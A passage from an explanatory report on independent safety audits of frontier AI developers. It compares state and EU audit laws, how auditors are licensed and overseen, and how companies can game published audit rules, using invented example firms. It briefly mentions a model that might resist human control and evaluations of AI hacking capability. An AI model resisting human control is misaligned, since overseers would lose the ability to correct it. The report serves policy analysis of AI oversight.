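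Cotra therefore wants outside investigators to work more like scientists, by forming hypotheses about risk, finding ways to test them and publishing as much of the evidence as they can. She expects developers to benefit because they mostly learn about each other's safety work from publications, which are rarely detailed enough to copy. The debate about standards could also include scientists outside the companies, who would suffer from a catastrophe too but have much less to gain from faster development. Readers could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to get away with choosing a friendly one.

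METR's report on the break-in at Hugging Face comes close to this standard. METR published an appendix on its methods, though not its prompts or code, and Cotra believes a careful reader can interpret the findings about as well as she can. METR's November report on Anthropic falls much further short because Anthropic redacted parts of it.

Brundage and colleagues start from the opposite premise, that many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and need experts to interpret them. Nobody should publish a working method for stealing a model, or the answers to a test about biological weapons. Publication also helps experts more than other readers, since a court or a clinic that receives 100 pages of technical evidence will still need somebody to explain it.

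The better approach depends on the claim. Cedar's records can show whether it ran a required test before a release, so an auditor can examine them in private and report the result with an assurance level. Whether Cedar's next model would resist human control is an open scientific question. Readers should put little weight on a private verdict about that, however much access the auditor had, and the auditor should publish all the evidence it safely can. Cotra accepts that trade secrets and limited staff will prevent complete transparency. Her employer, METR, would probably get more work if developers adopted her proposal, but it would also face closer scrutiny.

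### What the law requires of developers and auditors

Accounts of AI audit law conflict partly because some cover only duties already in force, while others include laws that have passed but not yet taken effect. No US state required frontier developers to undergo an independent safety audit in 2026, but Illinois will require one from 2028.

| Measure | Status | Duty on developers | Check on auditors |
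|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed in July 2026; audits start in 2028 | Annual independent audit | Rules on competence and financial interests |
| California SB 813 | Signed on 9 September 2026; criteria due by 1 January 2028 | None | State designation, with procedures for suspending or ending it |
| California AB 1405 | Signed on 9 September 2026 | None | State registry with standards |
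| EU Code of Practice | Published in July 2025; voluntary to sign | Outside evaluation in certain cases | Evaluators must be qualified and independent |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in Congress in July 2026 | None in force | Government licences, if it passes |
| White House Accord | Signed in September 2026 | Voluntary promise of outside audits | No legal enforcement |

#### Illinois

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts the Illinois law with California's and New York's laws and parts of the EU AI Act, which mainly require developers to assess and disclose their own risks. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits of frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The auditor gets all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published,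 but the developer can restrict note-taking and require the auditor to work on its premises.

The auditor's report must include much of what a reader needs to judge its credibility: the methods, the kind of information reviewed, any material breaches, the auditors' conflicts of interest and the lead auditor's signature. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and it must describe and justify its redactions as far as secrecy allows. State officials can also ask for the report, but the company may redact their copy too.

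The main limitation of the audit is that the company writes its own thresholds. The auditor checks whether the company has published a safety framework, follows it and avoids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Elm, the invented developer whose choice of baseline kept it below its threshold, could pass every year as long as it followed its framework honestly.

Companies also choose and pay their auditors. The law forbids either side from having a financial interest in the other, and it forbids payment that depends on the result. It does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a joint business like Accenture's with Anthropic would count. It also does not set an assurance level. It refers to "generally accepted auditing standards", but Brundage and colleagues found no universally accepted criteria for auditing frontier AI, so two auditors could apply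 quite different tests.

Penalties are at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The maximum first fine is roughly the price of an AAL-2 audit and at most 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue. A company with something to hide might prefer the fine to an audit, although the publicity could hurt it more. Under the Senate's version of the bill, published by the Illinois General Assembly, a federal law can replace these rules only if it also requires independent audits at least substantially as strict.

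#### California

California has done more to regulate auditors. In *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, SB 813's author called it a "first-in-the-nation framework" for independent assessments. But the bill's text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), expressly states that developers do not have to undergo an audit.

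The law instead requires a state agency to develop criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". Applicants must disclose their proposed methods and metrics. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing an organisation, taking into account misleading audit reports, conflicts of interest and poor record-keeping. Developers can still pay the organisations at market rates. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed the identified standards is relevant evidence but does not decide the case.

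CIO Dive reports that AB 1405 adds a registry of AI auditors, with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. A July 2025 version of the bill would also have let the public report auditors' misconduct, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). The state agency expected that version to cost between $5 million and $10 million a year.

The two states' approaches would work better together. Illinois requires audits but does not license the auditors. California will vet auditors, and a developer covered by the Illinois law could choose one that California had designated. Illinois could eventually require this. These audits would also give designated auditors work, which California does not guarantee them.

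#### The European Union

Reports on the EU disagree because some describe the AI Act and others the Code of Practice. The Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them, but not to use an outside evaluator, which is consistent with NPR's report that outside evaluation is only recommended. Koivula and Tlaie point out that the Code does require an independent assessment in some situations. In general, signatories must bring in qualified outside evaluators unless the model is at least as safe as a comparable one, or they have searched and found nobody suitable. Companies can decline to sign, as Meta did in 2025, but must then show in another way that they comply with the Act.

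### Who checks the auditors

Licensing can exclude incompetent auditors, but somebody has to repeat some of a licensed auditor's work to check whether a particular case was classified correctly. Brundage and colleagues propose a body modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which was created after the Enron scandal and inspects the auditors of US public companies. The proposed body could give a second auditor the same access as the first and compare their conclusions. It could also publish how often auditors agree, and could fine auditors or revoke their accreditation.

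Such a body would face pressure from governments, developers and auditors. Brundage and colleagues suggest several sources of funding and a board with many members from outside the industry, whom more than one government would help appoint. These safeguards would make it harder for any one interest to capture the body, but they might also slow decisions about rapidly changing technology.

A new non-profit, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), plans to do some of this work without official powers. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage calls the AEF-1 standard an early "bronze standard" and wants a more detailed "gold" one. AVERI has ties to the industry too. Its funders include current and former employees of frontier AI companies, and several developers have offered it free use of their models. It discloses these ties, and no single donor provides most of its money,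 but anyone who doubts METR's independence could raise similar doubts about AVERI.

#### Lessons from credit ratings

An overseer's task is easier if auditors have to publish their track records. In the United States, Securities and Exchange Commission rules require registered credit rating agencies to do so. The agencies publish their general methods, histories of individual ratings, and figures for how often bonds with each rating changed rating or defaulted over one, three and ten years. Each new rating comes with a form that explains its main assumptions and limitations. If an analyst leaves to work for a company he or she recently rated, the agency must check whether a conflict of interest influenced the rating.

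Under California's SB 813, designated organisations will report their methods and changes in funding every year, but they do not have to report how often they were wrong. The state agency could add this requirement to its criteria, which are not due until 2028.

Alder could publish a similar record. Suppose it labelled 100 incidents moderate a year ago, and 86 are still moderate, 11 are now severe and 3 are now minor. More labels have moved up than down, so Alder's first ratings may be too lenient, or early reports may tend to miss some of the harm. If the labels that moved up mostly concerned Cedar, an overseer would have good reason to look for favouritism.

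This method works less well for judgements about catastrophic risk. Some bonds default every year, but an auditor might spend many years calling models safe without any catastrophe to test its judgement. The auditor could instead make short-term predictions, such as whether a model will complete a particular hacking task within six months, and publish how often they come true.

US law also bars the Commission from regulating the substance of credit ratings or the methods behind them. A similar rule for AI would prevent the government from demanding a more lenient classification for a favoured company, but an overseer could still punish an auditor for hiding a conflict of interest or breaking its own procedure.

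#### Gaming published rules

The more an auditor reveals about its methods, the easier it is for companies to prepare for them. Birch's scoring rule, which counts safety documents in English, would soon lead companies to write many short ones. Brundage and colleagues warn that any measure can lose its value once companies aim for it. They also note that fixed standards may take years to update, while AI capabilities change within months.

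It is better for an auditor to publish its definitions and keep only its test questions private, because keeping all the rules secret would prevent some gaming but make favouritism much harder to detect. Cedar would know that Alder tests whether a model can break into a company network, but not which network Alder will simulate. Brundage and colleagues add that developers should promise not to keep or train on the tests, and that auditors can plant distinctive text in them to detect whether anyone has. A second auditor could check the private questions for bias, and the first could publish those that are safe to release once it stops using them.
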